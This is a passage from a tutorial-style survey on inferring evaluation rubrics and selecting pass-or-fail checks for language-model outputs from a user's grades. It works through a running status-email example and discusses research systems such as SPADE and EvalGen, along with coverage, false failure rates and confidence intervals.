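Without a draft rubric, a handful of grades can fit very different criteria. Suppose Marta has graded four status emails:

| Email | Words | Background section | Grade |
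|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | No | Good |
| 2 | 110 | No | Good |
| 3 | 180 | Yes | Bad |
| 4 | 210 | Yes | Bad |

The criteria "under 120 words" and "no background section" each explain all four grades. Ten more short emails without a background section wouldn't help tell the two criteria apart, because every email would meet both.

A fifth email of 215 words with no background section would separate the two explanations. If Marta grades it good, a word limit can't explain the bad grades on emails 3 and 4, since this one is longer than both. If she grades it bad, leaving out the background isn't enough to make an email good. A 130-word email would be a less useful test, because a good grade would rule out a limit of 120 words but not one of 150.

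Marta needs one more email because her judgment may depend on the combination of length and background. She may want emails to be both short and free of background, or she may accept an email that is long or has background, but not both. A short email with a background section settles this, and she can make one by adding two sentences of history to email 1.

The most useful email to grade next is usually one on which the remaining explanations of Marta's grades disagree. She can ask a model for several different criteria that fit all her grades so far, then find or write an email that passes some and fails others. This assumes her grades are consistent, since one careless grade could rule out the right criterion.

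Real emails differ in far more than two ways. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and four graded emails cover at most four of those combinations. A model that infers a rubric from four emails has to fill in the rest from what people usually want in a status email, which may be a good guess but isn't evidence about Marta. A single comment on email 3 ("skip the background, he was there") would have saved her most of this work.

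Some criteria can't be inferred from the grades, so Marta has to add them by hand. None of the four emails insults a colleague, for example, so nothing in the grades suggests a rule against it. Asgari and colleagues warn of the same problem with their method for measuring how much each check contributes. A useful check can score zero because no labelled output contained the fault it guards against.

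### From comments to a rubric

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, start from documents on which reviewers have left comments, each tied to a particular passage. Their method tests a rubric by whether it can predict those comments:

1. A model reads the comments and writes a first rubric. Each criterion states when it applies, what to object to and how it differs from similar criteria, and it includes example passages with the reviewer's comments.
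2. For each passage, a model that can't see the real comment uses the rubric to write the comment it expects, and lists the criteria it used.
3. A model judge compares the two comments and scores the match from 0 to 10.
4. A model looks at each comparison next to the criteria behind it, then adds, splits, clarifies or merges criteria.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run for ten rounds, and the researchers keep the version that best predicts comments on a separate set of documents.

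The first rubric for one reviewer of students' research proposals had five criteria, including missing citations and marketing language. The final rubric had nine, including new ones for flagging literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and for noting things that deserve praise.

Across nine tasks, the average match was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the final one. Most of that gain comes from seven tasks in which a language model had written the "reviewer's" comments from an existing rubric, so there was certainly a rubric to find. The match improved by about 2.4 points on those tasks, but by only 0.4 and 0.7 on the two with naturally occurring comments.

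The research proposals are the closest to Marta's case because all the comments came from one person. The method had 118 comments on seven proposals to learn from, but the match rose only from 3.00 to 3.42. Repeated runs varied by roughly as much, so this may be noise. The method was also given the passages to comment on. The experiment didn't test whether a rubric can find the faults or lead to the right grade, and Marta needs one that does both.

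Comments are still a good source of criteria, since the nine drawn from the proposals are specific and easy to check. Marta could comment on ten old drafts and ask a model to sort her remarks into criteria, with her own words as the examples. The resulting criteria may not cover everything she would object to.

### From the user's own writing to a rubric

Even if Marta has no comments or grades, she has years of sent emails. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) infer a rubric from such texts alone. A model reads some of a person's past writing and proposes yes-or-no criteria, each about a single feature. The method then checks every criterion against the same texts. At its strictest setting, it drops any criterion that even one text fails.

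Many of the criteria that survive will be true of almost any competent text. The researchers therefore train the model that writes the rubrics, using another text by the same person and several imitations by language models. The reward depends on this product:

σ(κ(S − S₁)) × σ(κ(S − S₂)) × … × σ(κ(S − Sₘ))

S is the rubric's score for the person's own text, and S₁ to Sₘ are its scores for the imitations. The function σ turns each difference between S and an imitation's score into a number between 0 and 1, and κ sets how sharply that number changes with the difference. The product is high only if the real text scores higher than every imitation. When the researchers left this product out, the model learned to write criteria that nearly everything passed. On Amazon reviews, both the users' own texts and almost all the imitations passed 100% of the time.

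The table shows how often a text met every criterion in the inferred rubric, for one of the two full versions of the method. The plain prompt used no retrieved examples of the person's writing. The best imitation came from a model with extra training on users' texts.

| Task | Person's own text | Plain prompt | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 27% | 91% |
| Reddit posts | 85% | 22% | 77% |
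| News headlines | 83% | 33% | 81% |

The rubrics easily distinguish a person's writing from ordinary model output, but barely from a good imitation. That may be fine for Marta, who would be delighted with one. The bigger problem is that the experiment measures whether a rubric can be used to identify an author's writing, and nobody asked the authors which text they preferred.

Marta can't train a model on thousands of other people's texts, but she can have an ordinary one propose criteria from her emails and drop any that some of her emails fail. Qiu and colleagues tried this with a large model without that training. It did reasonably well on Amazon reviews, where 79% of the users' own texts passed, compared with only 26% of those generated from the plain prompt. On headlines the figures were 77% and 64%, so the rubrics had captured little that was personal. The model produced no usable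 rubric for 13% to 19% of users, depending on the task.

### Comparing outputs and correcting the result

Attune, the tool that Chopra and colleagues built after watching their 12 participants, can start without grades or past writing, using only a set of texts, a short task description and a scale from the user. A model compares randomly sampled pairs of texts, picks a winner or declares a tie, and lists its reasons. Attune merges the reasons into criteria and checks every text against each one. It then looks for scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible, because the comparisons can conflict, as when a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Finally, it describes each score with rules. In a task about injured patients, for example, one rule combined slow capillary refill with an altered mental state.

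The user can then drag a text to a different score, change a rule, add or delete a criterion, or ask for a change in a chat window. Attune keeps any text the user has placed where it is and recalculates the other scores around it. In the first study, participants used a simpler tool that rewrote its prompt and rescored everything after every instruction, and they complained that small requests had unpredictable effects.

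The researchers tested Attune on three datasets with expert scores: the severity of 86 patients' injuries, the persuasiveness of 500 essays and the relevance of 500 products to a search. They simulated a user's feedback and gave the same information to a program that automatically improves a judge's prompt. The table shows how often each method's score exactly matched the experts' score.

| Data and method | No feedback | One example per score | Written rules |
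|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, Attune | 60% | 63% | 86% |
| Patients, improved prompt | 36% | 46% | 78% |
| Essays, Attune | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| Essays, improved prompt | 12% | 31% | 41% |
| Products, Attune | 56% | 57% | 62% |
| Products, improved prompt | 54% | 54% | 56% |

Attune was ahead throughout. Giving one example per score helped a lot with essays but hardly at all with products. On the patients, it gained three points, or about three people, but the examples had already set four patients' scores.

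Written rules did better than examples in every row. However, the rules were the datasets' own scoring guidelines, which the researchers matched to Attune's criteria by hand. Someone who can't phrase her criteria has no such guidelines. Still, the comparison suggests that when Marta can state a rule, she should do so rather than rely on a model to infer it from examples.

Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Most of them quickly accepted the criteria it had found. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. A participant scoring leases deleted a criterion that applied to only one contract. On average, the experts rated their control over the scores at 4 out of 5, but they had no other tool to compare it with,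 and this rating doesn't measure whether the scores were right.

Attune's first list of criteria comes from the model's reasons, not the user's, and Chopra and colleagues caution that these reasons may not be what caused the model's choices. The list is best used as a prompt for the user's own thinking. Marta can get much of the benefit without the software. She can have a model compare six emails in all 15 possible pairs, then collect its reasons and cross out the ones she doesn't care about.

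### Leaving the criteria unstated

Skipping the rubric and putting graded emails straight into the judge's prompt would be less work, but results with this approach are mixed. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 80 graded examples, and its scores moved only slightly closer to people's. Yoshida and colleagues gave a model the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric. This raised the average match across all nine tasks from 2.90 to 3.97, but made no real difference on the research proposals (3.00 without the comments, 3.05 with them).

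Longer personal histories didn't reliably help either. Qiu and colleagues gave a large model a person's past texts and had it score new ones from 1 to 5. This worked fairly well for Amazon reviews. On Reddit posts, though, it scored some generic model output above the person's own writing, and on headlines its scores followed no clear pattern. But in experiments by Huynh and colleagues, GPT-4o graded essays better with samples and extra context, so a few of Marta's graded emails are still worth trying.

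*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) tested more directly whether turning a history into criteria helps. Its system writes a story, criticises it from a simulated user's point of view and revises it. One version used only the user's raw history, and another also used three to five criteria that a model had inferred from it. When the histories recorded a choice between two plots, the version with criteria won 86% of the comparisons. When the histories contained four film reviews and ratings, it scored 7.36 out of 10 against 7.53 for the raw history, so the criteria didn't help. This is only indirect evidence for a personal test suite, because language models judged both tests and the task was to write stories, not to grade them.

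A statistical correction leaves the judge's prompt alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. Maia Polo and colleagues fit one to between 20 and 320 human grades. For good-or-bad grades it comes down to this:

P(the person grades it good) = σ(z/b − a)

The judge's leaning towards "good" is z, and the grades determine a and b. If the judge is too generous, a rises and fewer outputs count as good. Across six judges and two datasets, the corrected scores were on average closer to people's scores than the raw scores were.

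The simple version can't change which of two emails the judge ranks higher, because as long as b is positive, a higher z gives a higher probability. It can make a lenient judge stricter, but it can't make the judge account for Marta's dislike of background sections. For that, she would have to add the background section to the formula as a separate feature, which she could do only if she had already found the criterion. The correction is useful once she has a decent rubric and the judge ranks her emails sensibly but passes too many.

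A judge can even learn a standard that nobody has put into words. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained short sequences of numbers that go in front of a judge's prompt. Agreement with human ratings of chatbot replies rose for all four models tested, and one model did just as well without the written rubric. The training took 9,615 rated replies. At one email a week, Marta would need about 185 years to rate that many, and she couldn't tell from the trained numbers what the judge had learned.

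### Habits that the user doesn't endorse

All these methods learn from what a person has done, which may not be what she wants. Suppose Marta opens every status email with an apology for its length. A method like that of Qiu and colleagues would keep "opens with an apology" as a criterion because every email meets it, and the training would reward it because imitations are less likely to apologise. The quirks that best identify a writer can easily be the ones she wants to lose. Qiu and colleagues accept that only the user can define her preferences and that their method treats them as fixed.

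Comments are safer because an objection at least expresses a judgement, but they depend on which drafts the person happened to read. For example, a reviewer who sees seven proposals with poor citations will produce a rubric mostly about citations.

The best reason to prefer an inferred rubric to unstated criteria, even when both agree with Marta's grades equally well, is that she can read the rubric and correct it. If it includes "opens with an apology", she can delete that line. If the judge picks up the same habit from 30 old emails in its prompt, the habit may affect the scores just as much, but there is no line for her to delete.

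But reading a rubric is a weak check. People spot a criterion that doesn't belong more easily than a missing one, and the model may be using a plausible phrase in a strange sense. One of Attune's users spent time working out what "Number of Relevant Examples" meant. Most users also looked through the criteria once, near the start, and rarely went back to them.

Marta will learn more if she asks, for each criterion, whether she would mark down an otherwise good email for breaking it. If she isn't sure, she can write such an email and grade it. She should also test the finished rubric on graded emails she didn't use when writing it.

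Once Marta has corrected the rubric, she shouldn't let a model tidy it up unsupervised. Asgari and colleagues also worked with answers that people had labelled for unsupported claims. Revising a rubric with 48 of these labels raised the share of acceptable answers it passed in a separate set from 43% to 71%. The researchers then asked the model to review the rubric for gaps and ambiguities, without any labels. After one round, the share fell to 46% because the model had restored strict requirements that the human graders didn't apply. When the model could only delete or merge criteria, the share stayed at about 70%. On another dataset, even this restricted review lowered the score by several points, so Marta should approve each deletion herself.

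## Generating pass-or-fail checks and selecting them by the user's grades

A model judge can apply the corrected rubric by reading all of it for each output, or Marta can turn each criterion into assertions, which are checks that return pass or fail. An assertion can be a few lines of code or a single question to a model. A language model can write dozens of them in a minute, but many will be wrong, so someone has to choose which to keep. SPADE and EvalGen, two research systems from 2024, make that choice by comparing the checks' results with a person's grades.

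### From a prompt edit to a Python check

People rarely change a prompt that works. If Marta adds "don't explain what the migration is for" to her Friday prompt, she has probably just read an email that explained it. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats every edit to a prompt as evidence of a failure that the person editing it saw. The system compares successive versions of a prompt and has GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, turn the changes into checks. It is meant for developers whose software sends one prompt many times with different data.

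The example is a film service that writes each user a note about why a particular film would suit them. The developer's prompt goes through seven versions. The third asks for a concise note, and the fourth adds a limit of 100 words, presumably because "concise" hadn't been enough. The fifth replaces a general request to match the user's interests with an instruction to mention the film's genre and any actors it shares with films the user has watched. The seventh forbids any mention of race, ethnicity or other sensitive attributes.

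SPADE turns the fifth edit into checks in three steps:

1. It lists the sentences that the developer removed and added.
2. GPT-4 sorts the edit into a category, here an instruction to include something, and writes criteria in plain words. The note should mention the genre, and the shared actors should be accurate. The categories come from the prompt histories of 19 real applications.
3. GPT-4 writes a Python function for each criterion. The genre function looks up the film's genre and passes the note if that word appears in it. The actors function asks a model whether the note includes the shared actors and whether they are correct, and passes the note if both answers are yes.

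Both functions have faults. If the film's record gives the genre as "science fiction", the genre function fails a note that calls it "sci-fi". If the record has no genre, the function searches for an empty piece of text, which Python finds in every note, so every note passes. The actors function will probably fail a good note about a film that shares no actors with anything the user has watched. Marta wouldn't spot these faults from the functions' names, and might not spot them from the code, but she could notice them by comparing the functions' results with her own grades.

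SPADE lets GPT-4 write several alternative functions for a vague criterion. For "concise", one might allow three sentences, another 25 words, and a third might use a model to judge whether the note is concise. The developer in the example settled on 100 words, so the 25-word version would have failed many acceptable notes. GPT-4 also made plain mistakes, such as checking that a chatbot avoided unrelated ideas by searching its answers for phrases like "unrelated". Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they would still have to guess what Marta means by "concise".

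Marta may not have saved old versions of her prompt, but her past conversations contain similar evidence. A follow-up message like "shorter, and drop the background" records two failures in her own words. Her current prompt is a weaker source. Shankar and colleagues found that GPT-4 overlooked parts of a prompt when it wrote checks for the whole prompt at once, and people sometimes delete an instruction while still expecting the behaviour. Edits are also incomplete because they record only the failures that the author noticed and tried to fix.

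The current prompt can still give her a first list. Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTEVALS*, collected 2,087 prompts from a public library and had GPT-4o write criteria for them, about six per prompt. For a prompt that asks for at most five highlights from a financial table, they give "no more than five highlights" as a good criterion because it is easy to measure. They consider "specific and not overly broad" bad because it is vague, and correct grammar bad because it isn't specific to the prompt. Small models trained on these lists matched them about 21% better than GPT-4o did. But GPT-4o had also written the lists, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand, so the result is weak evidence of which criteria the developers would have chosen.

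### Coverage and false failure rate

SPADE generated 15 to 106 candidate checks for each of the nine applications Shankar and colleagues tested it on. Keeping all of them was useless because at least one check failed every output. Some checks crashed, and others required an exact phrase that no output contained.

Two numbers measure how well a set of checks matches a person's grades. An output fails the set if it fails any check.

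coverage = bad outputs that fail the set / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail the set / all good outputs

Suppose Marta has graded 12 emails. Emails 1 to 4 are bad and emails 5 to 12 are good. She has four candidate checks:

| Check | Bad emails it fails | Good emails it fails |
|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words | 1, 2 | 5 |
| No filler | 2, 3 | 6 |
| Includes every number in the notes | 3, 4 | none |
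| Opens with "Hi" | 1 | 7, 8 |

Each check looks acceptable on its own, since none fails more than two of the eight good emails (25%). Together they catch all four bad emails (100% coverage) but also fail four good ones (a 50% false failure rate). False failures accumulate as a set grows, because each new check can fail good outputs that the others passed. At worst, the set's false failure rate is the sum of its checks' rates.

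The word limit and the check for numbers form the smallest set that catches all four bad emails and fails only one good email. Marta can find this set by looking at the table, but each new check doubles the number of possible sets, and 50 checks can form more than a quadrillion.

### The smallest set that does the job

Choosing the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Shankar and colleagues show this using a classic problem called set cover. Given a collection of items and a list of overlapping groups, the aim is to pick the fewest groups that together include every item. Any set cover problem becomes one about checks if each item stands for a bad output and each group for a check that fails exactly the outputs in that group. If no check fails a good output and the set has to catch every bad one, the smallest set of checks solves the set cover problem.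 A fast method for choosing checks would therefore solve set cover quickly too.

In practice the cases are small enough for ordinary software. SPADE writes the choice as an integer program, which is a list of sums and limits in which every unknown is a whole number, here 0 or 1:

minimise x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ, subject to

- uᵢ ≤ the sum of xⱼ over all checks j that fail bad output i
- (sum of all uᵢ) / (number of bad outputs) ≥ α
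- zᵢ ≥ xⱼ for every check j that fails good output i
- (sum of all zᵢ) / (number of good outputs) ≤ τ

Here xⱼ is 1 if SPADE keeps check j. The first limit lets uᵢ be 1 only if some kept check fails bad output i, so the second requires coverage of at least α. The third forces zᵢ to be 1 if any kept check fails good output i, so the fourth keeps the false failure rate at or below τ. A standard solver solved the problem for each application in about a second or less.

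The smallest set can omit a check that Marta still needs. Her best pair leaves out the check for filler because the word limit and the check for numbers happen to catch emails 2 and 3 without it. If a model later wrote 140 words of filler around the right numbers, the email would pass.

SPADE's remedy is a rule about redundancy. One check subsumes another if it fails every output that the other fails, as "at most 150 words" subsumes "at most 300 words". The second version of the program minimises a different total:

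(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ) + (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

The new term sⱼ is 1 if check j is neither kept nor subsumed by a kept check. Dropping a redundant check now lowers the total, but dropping the check for filler doesn't change it. Marta's total is 4 whether she keeps two checks and leaves out two, or keeps three and leaves out one, so the formula doesn't force the solver to keep the filler check. In the published test, though, the solver kept every usable check that the others didn't make redundant.

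GPT-4 decides which checks subsume others, and about 82% of the pairs it named were correct. The graded outputs can expose some of its errors, because a check can't subsume another if it passes an output that the other fails.

### Results on nine applications

The applications ranged from reviewing code to suggesting outfits, with roughly 75 graded outputs each. Shankar and colleagues set α to 0.6 and τ to 0.25. Their baseline kept every check that, on its own, failed no more than 25% of the good outputs. These are the averages:

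| Method | Candidates kept | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56% | 99.7% | 32% |
| SPADE, smallest set | 5% | 75% | 12% |
| SPADE with subsumption | 42% | 93% | 10% |

The paper describes the last row as 14% fewer assertions and a 21% lower false failure rate than the baseline, but both figures are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, SPADE kept about a quarter fewer assertions and cut the false failure rate by two-thirds, but its coverage was seven points lower.

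The outfit application shows the problem with judging checks one at a time. The baseline kept 67 checks, each within the limit, but together they failed 88% of the good outfits. SPADE kept 40 checks, which together failed only 22%, but coverage fell from 97% to 62%.

These results are less impressive than they look. The researchers measured both methods on the same outputs that SPADE had used to choose its checks. SPADE had to keep the false failure rate of its whole set below 25% on those outputs and the baseline didn't, so SPADE was guaranteed a lower rate in the four applications where the baseline exceeded that limit. There were no held-out grades (grades used only to test the checks, not to build them), so nobody knows how well the sets would have done on new outputs. For eight of the nine applications, the researchers also graded the outputs themselves, according to whether each one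 followed the prompt, which is easier to check than whether an email sounds like Marta.

The risk of selecting checks using only a few grades is clearest in the smallest sets. For an application that writes welcome emails to new customers, a single check caught all 55 bad outputs and failed none of the 43 good ones. Most of the bad emails did not encourage the customer to get in touch. A suite with only that check would have a perfect record on these emails but would miss almost any other fault.

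### Grading while the candidates run

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, present EvalGen, which brings the user into the process earlier. It works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria. The user edits them, deletes some, adds others, and chooses code or a model judge for each. Users can also grade at least five outputs before they see any suggestions.
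2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. EvalGen runs each one on all the outputs as soon as it is ready and discards those that are obviously broken, such as code that crashes.
3. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs as good or bad and can explain why an output is bad.
4. After each grade, EvalGen updates its estimate of how well every candidate matches the user, and picks the next output to show.
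5. When the user stops, EvalGen keeps the best-matching candidate for each criterion, within a limit on false failures that the user can set.
6. A report card compares each kept check with the grades and gives the coverage and false failure rate of the whole set. The user can then run the checks on outputs that nobody has graded.

The user grades during a wait they would have had anyway. Generating several candidate checks for each criterion also makes it more likely that at least one works.

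To pick the next output, EvalGen estimates how likely each one is to be bad. It looks at the pass rate of every check that the output fails. Failing a check that almost nothing passes is weak evidence, while failing one that almost everything passes is a warning sign. Both the preprint and the published paper give this formula for the score of an output e:

σ(e) = sum over all checks f of (pass rate of f) × f(e)

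Because f(e) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the formula adds up the pass rates of the checks that an output passes. It should add up those of the checks the output fails, since the accompanying text gives a score of 0 to an output that fails nothing. Replacing f(e) with 1 − f(e) corrects the formula. With three checks whose pass rates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, an email that fails only the first should score 0.9, but the printed formula gives it 0.7. An email that passes all three should score 0, but the formula gives it 1.6.

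If the software contained the same mistake, it would have done little harm. An output's printed and intended scores always add up to the same total, so the mistake just reverses the ranking. EvalGen alternates between high and low scores to collect both good and bad outputs, and it would still collect both if the ranking were reversed. Shankar and colleagues compared this policy with three others, using 16 grades per trial. Random choice gave widely varying results. The other three policies did better, but alternating wasn't consistently the best of them.

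### What the alignment score means

EvalGen ranks checks by an alignment score. With C for coverage and F for the false failure rate, both as fractions, the score is:

alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

This is the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F, an average that stays low if either number is low. A set that fails every output has C = 1 and F = 1, so it scores 0. A set that fails nothing also scores 0, and a perfect set scores 1.

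The researchers tried EvalGen and SPADE on two applications that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an older model. One extracted facts from 84 doctor-patient conversations and had to leave out personal details. The other wrote descriptions of 100 products from their specifications and customer reviews.

| Application and system | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
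| Medical, EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Medical, SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Products, EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Products, SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

For EvalGen's product checks, the score is 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or 0.66. It combines the share of bad descriptions the checks failed with the share of good ones they passed, so it isn't the share of verdicts that were right. The checks failed about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and about 20 of the 51 good ones. The medical checks caught only a third of the bad summaries, which is a serious gap because personal information was one of the common faults in those summaries.

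A check that failed outputs by coin flip would have a coverage of 0.5 and a false failure rate of 0.5, and would score 0.50, slightly more than the medical checks got. The medical checks are still more informative, because they failed bad summaries about three times as often as good ones. They score low because they rarely fail anything. Marta should look at the two rates separately and decide which kind of mistake matters more to her.

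Rates like these also blur comparisons between models. If a share b of a model's outputs is bad, the share that fails the checks is:

bC + (1 − b)F

The product checks would fail 46% of the descriptions from a model that writes 20% bad ones, and 53% from a model that writes 40% bad ones. The second model writes twice as many bad descriptions, but its failure rate is only seven points higher. Even this small gap depends on the checks working equally well on both models, and it ignores the chance variation from a small number of tasks.

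In the comparison with SPADE, EvalGen used only 16 grades per application, while SPADE had all of them. But EvalGen's criteria came from the researchers, two of whom had also graded the outputs. SPADE had to find its own criteria, and added some that nobody wanted, such as a neutral tone for the medical summaries. To detect negative reviews in the product descriptions, SPADE wrote a function that searched for phrases such as "never order", which a sales text is unlikely to contain. EvalGen ended up with a model judge that checked whether the description was positive throughout. EvalGen's gain on products is therefore probably due largely to the human criteria, and the test can't separate their effect from that of the selection method. On the medical task, EvalGen used fewer checks but matched the grades no better than SPADE.

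The researchers also had to raise the limit on false failures from 10% to 40% before SPADE could find a workable set of checks for the products.

The score can also rank a useless check above a perfect one when EvalGen applies it to one criterion at a time, because the user gives each output a single overall grade. Suppose one in ten of Marta's bad emails criticises a colleague. A perfect check for criticism would fail only those emails, so it would have a coverage of 0.1, no false failures and a score of 0.18. A check that failed a random fifth of all emails would score about 0.32. Marta can avoid this by grading each criterion separately, at least for rare faults, or by planting the fault in a few emails, as in her reversal test.

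### Code or a model judge

Code suits criteria that can be checked by counting or matching text. The professionals who tried EvalGen preferred code for format, length and required or forbidden phrases, and model judges for criteria that were fuzzier or needed outside knowledge. Several wanted to read the code and pick the best version themselves, which was faster than grading. They found model judges harder to trust, partly because they couldn't correct them as easily.

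But a criterion that seems easy to check with code can still have two meanings. In the EvalGen study, a model had to list the well-known people, companies and other entities mentioned in a tweet, and the prompt told it not to extract hashtags. Every participant included this as a criterion. For two of them, EvalGen produced the same check, which failed any output containing the character "#". One participant accepted "Nike" from a tweet that said "#Nike", as long as the model dropped the symbol, and the check matched that participant's grades. The other didn't want Nike listed at all if it came from a hashtag, but an output that said "Nike" still passed the check.

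More grades from the second participant wouldn't have helped, because EvalGen could only choose among the candidate checks, and all of them were based on the same wrong interpretation of the criterion. That participant needed a check that also used the tweet's text, collected its hashtags, and looked for the same names in the output. Code could do this for "#Nike" but would struggle with a slogan such as "#justdoit", which requires knowing the company behind it. Shankar and colleagues note that the second participant arrived at this interpretation of the criterion only after grading several outputs.

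Marta could run into the same problem with the colleague in her notes. A check that searches for the colleague's name is right if she never wants the director to see that name, but it would fail "Priya finished the import on Tuesday". If she only objects to criticism, she needs a model judge. Her other criteria divide up like this:

| Criterion | Checker | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words in the body | Code | The code counts the greeting or sign-off |
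| Gives the launch date as 21 March | Code or model | Code rejects "March 21st", or passes an email that also gives the old date as current |
| No filler | Model | The judge has no access to the notes |
| Sounds like her | Marta, or a model she has tested | The judge rewards polished prose |

Generated checking code is often too strict. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, describes a model-written check for Markdown formatting that required a heading, a list and emphasised text in every answer. Human reviewers relaxed it to require any one of these. They also found a data-format check that counted words as well, so an answer that was too long but correctly formatted would have lost points for both length and format.

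A single criterion may need several rules. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests programming agents, can require both that an old software component is gone and that its replacement is present. The benchmark uses fixed rules where they are enough, and other judges for questions such as whether the agent worked in the right order. Each check also specifies the evidence to examine, such as the code changes or the record of the agent's actions. Marta should likewise state whether each check needs the email alone or the notes as well.

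When a criterion is explicit, code and models can agree closely. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested AI agents that handle simulated phone calls. Two model judges each agreed with code on about 99% of 744 individual checks, such as whether the agent had called a required tool. When a judge assessed calls against assertions written in prose, it agreed with the code on 76 of 88 calls. Giving the judge explicit checks and the matching evidence raised this to 85. Both the code and a model made mistakes. The code misread spoken postal codes, while the model overlooked a clause and, in another case, reached a verdict that contradicted the evidence it had quoted. Marta can compare code with a model the same way she compares two judges.

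An output can pass every formal check without being good. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that tests and pattern matching usually can't detect a poor interaction with the user, misleading claims about what an agent has verified, or a partly met requirement. A good output can also fail a check. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed even though it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. A more accurate checker would also have failed it, because the criterion itself was wrong.

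### Checks that work on another model's outputs

Newer tools have automated more of this process. *AutoMetrics* (2025) shows a model high-scoring and low-scoring outputs, asks how they differ, and turns each difference into a separate measure. It also generates code, tries it on a sample, and has a model repair it once if it crashes. This gets rid of broken code, but it doesn't catch a function that runs without errors while searching for the wrong thing.

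*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) goes further by having a model revise its checks repeatedly. The system starts with outputs labelled correct or incorrect and has a model write several small sets of Python checks. In each of 20 rounds, it picks a promising set and has a model diagnose the wrong verdicts and write up to three revised sets. It favours sets that are accurate, small and little explored. It also gives a bonus to sets that accept more than half of the correct outputs and reject more than half of the incorrect ones, which discourages checks that pass everything.

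The final sets contained one to six checks. The researchers fitted them to outputs from GPT-4.1 and then applied them unchanged to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives F1 scores for checks written by GPT-5.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of passing outputs that were correct and the share of correct outputs that passed.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1, first checks | GPT-4.1, final checks | Gemini, first checks | Gemini, final checks |
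|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 43.9 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling functions) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 25.1 | 37.1 |

Most of the improvement on mathematics and programming carried over to the other model, but none of the improvement on ComplexFuncBench did. Four of the five models that wrote checks for that benchmark started with the same score, 49.7, on Gemini's outputs. A set of checks that passes every output would get this score if a third of the outputs were correct, so GPT-5.4's final checks probably passed nearly everything that Gemini wrote.

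If Marta grades only her current model's emails, she will likewise end up with checks for that model's habits. Those checks may miss a rival's faults entirely and make the rival look better than it is. She should grade some emails from each model she wants to compare, and calculate coverage and the false failure rate separately for each. The labels in this experiment came from benchmarks with definite answers, so it is unclear whether checks of taste would carry over better or worse.

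Other tools focus on tuning a model judge. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) describes a feature for software teams. People grade examples on each criterion separately, which avoids the problem of a single grade for everything. The user then writes a prompt for the judge, sees how closely its scores match the human ones, and can sort the examples to find disagreements. The tool also saves an earlier score as a baseline, so the user can see whether a new prompt is better.

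Yan's *AlignEval* describes an app in which the user marks outputs as pass or fail before writing any criteria. The app splits the graded outputs into one set for improving the judge and another for testing it. Marta can do the same with a spreadsheet. She could use 20 graded emails to choose and correct her checks, then run the finished checks once on ten others. If she changes a check because of what she sees in those ten, they no longer count as held-out examples, and she needs newly graded emails for testing.

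Before any of this, Marta can try a simpler test. Anthropic recommends keeping a known good output for every task and confirming that it passes all the checks. Marta already has the emails she wrote before she started using a model. If one she was happy to send fails a check, either the check is wrong or what she wants has changed.

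## How much a small suite can show

Once Marta has checks she trusts, she can run a model on her tasks and count the passes. Suppose she extends her suite from three past weeks to 30, and a model writes an acceptable email for 24 of them. Its score is 80%, but it might have scored 70% or 90% on a different 30 weeks, or on a second run of the same 30.

### The interval around a score

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the model's true pass rate, meaning the share it would pass if Marta had an endless supply of similar weeks. If she kept drawing new sets of 30 weeks and calculating an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For pass-or-fail results, the Wilson interval works well:

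(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of passes, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 24 passes in 30, the interval is 0.766 ± 0.139, or roughly 63% to 90%. The model may fail anywhere from about one email in ten to more than one in three.

The usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is simpler and gives 66% to 94%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for benchmarks with many questions, but it can fail badly on a small suite. If a model passes all 30 tasks, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the model could still write a bad email. The Wilson interval for the same result is 89% to 100%. For three passes on Marta's original three tasks, it would be 44% to 100%.

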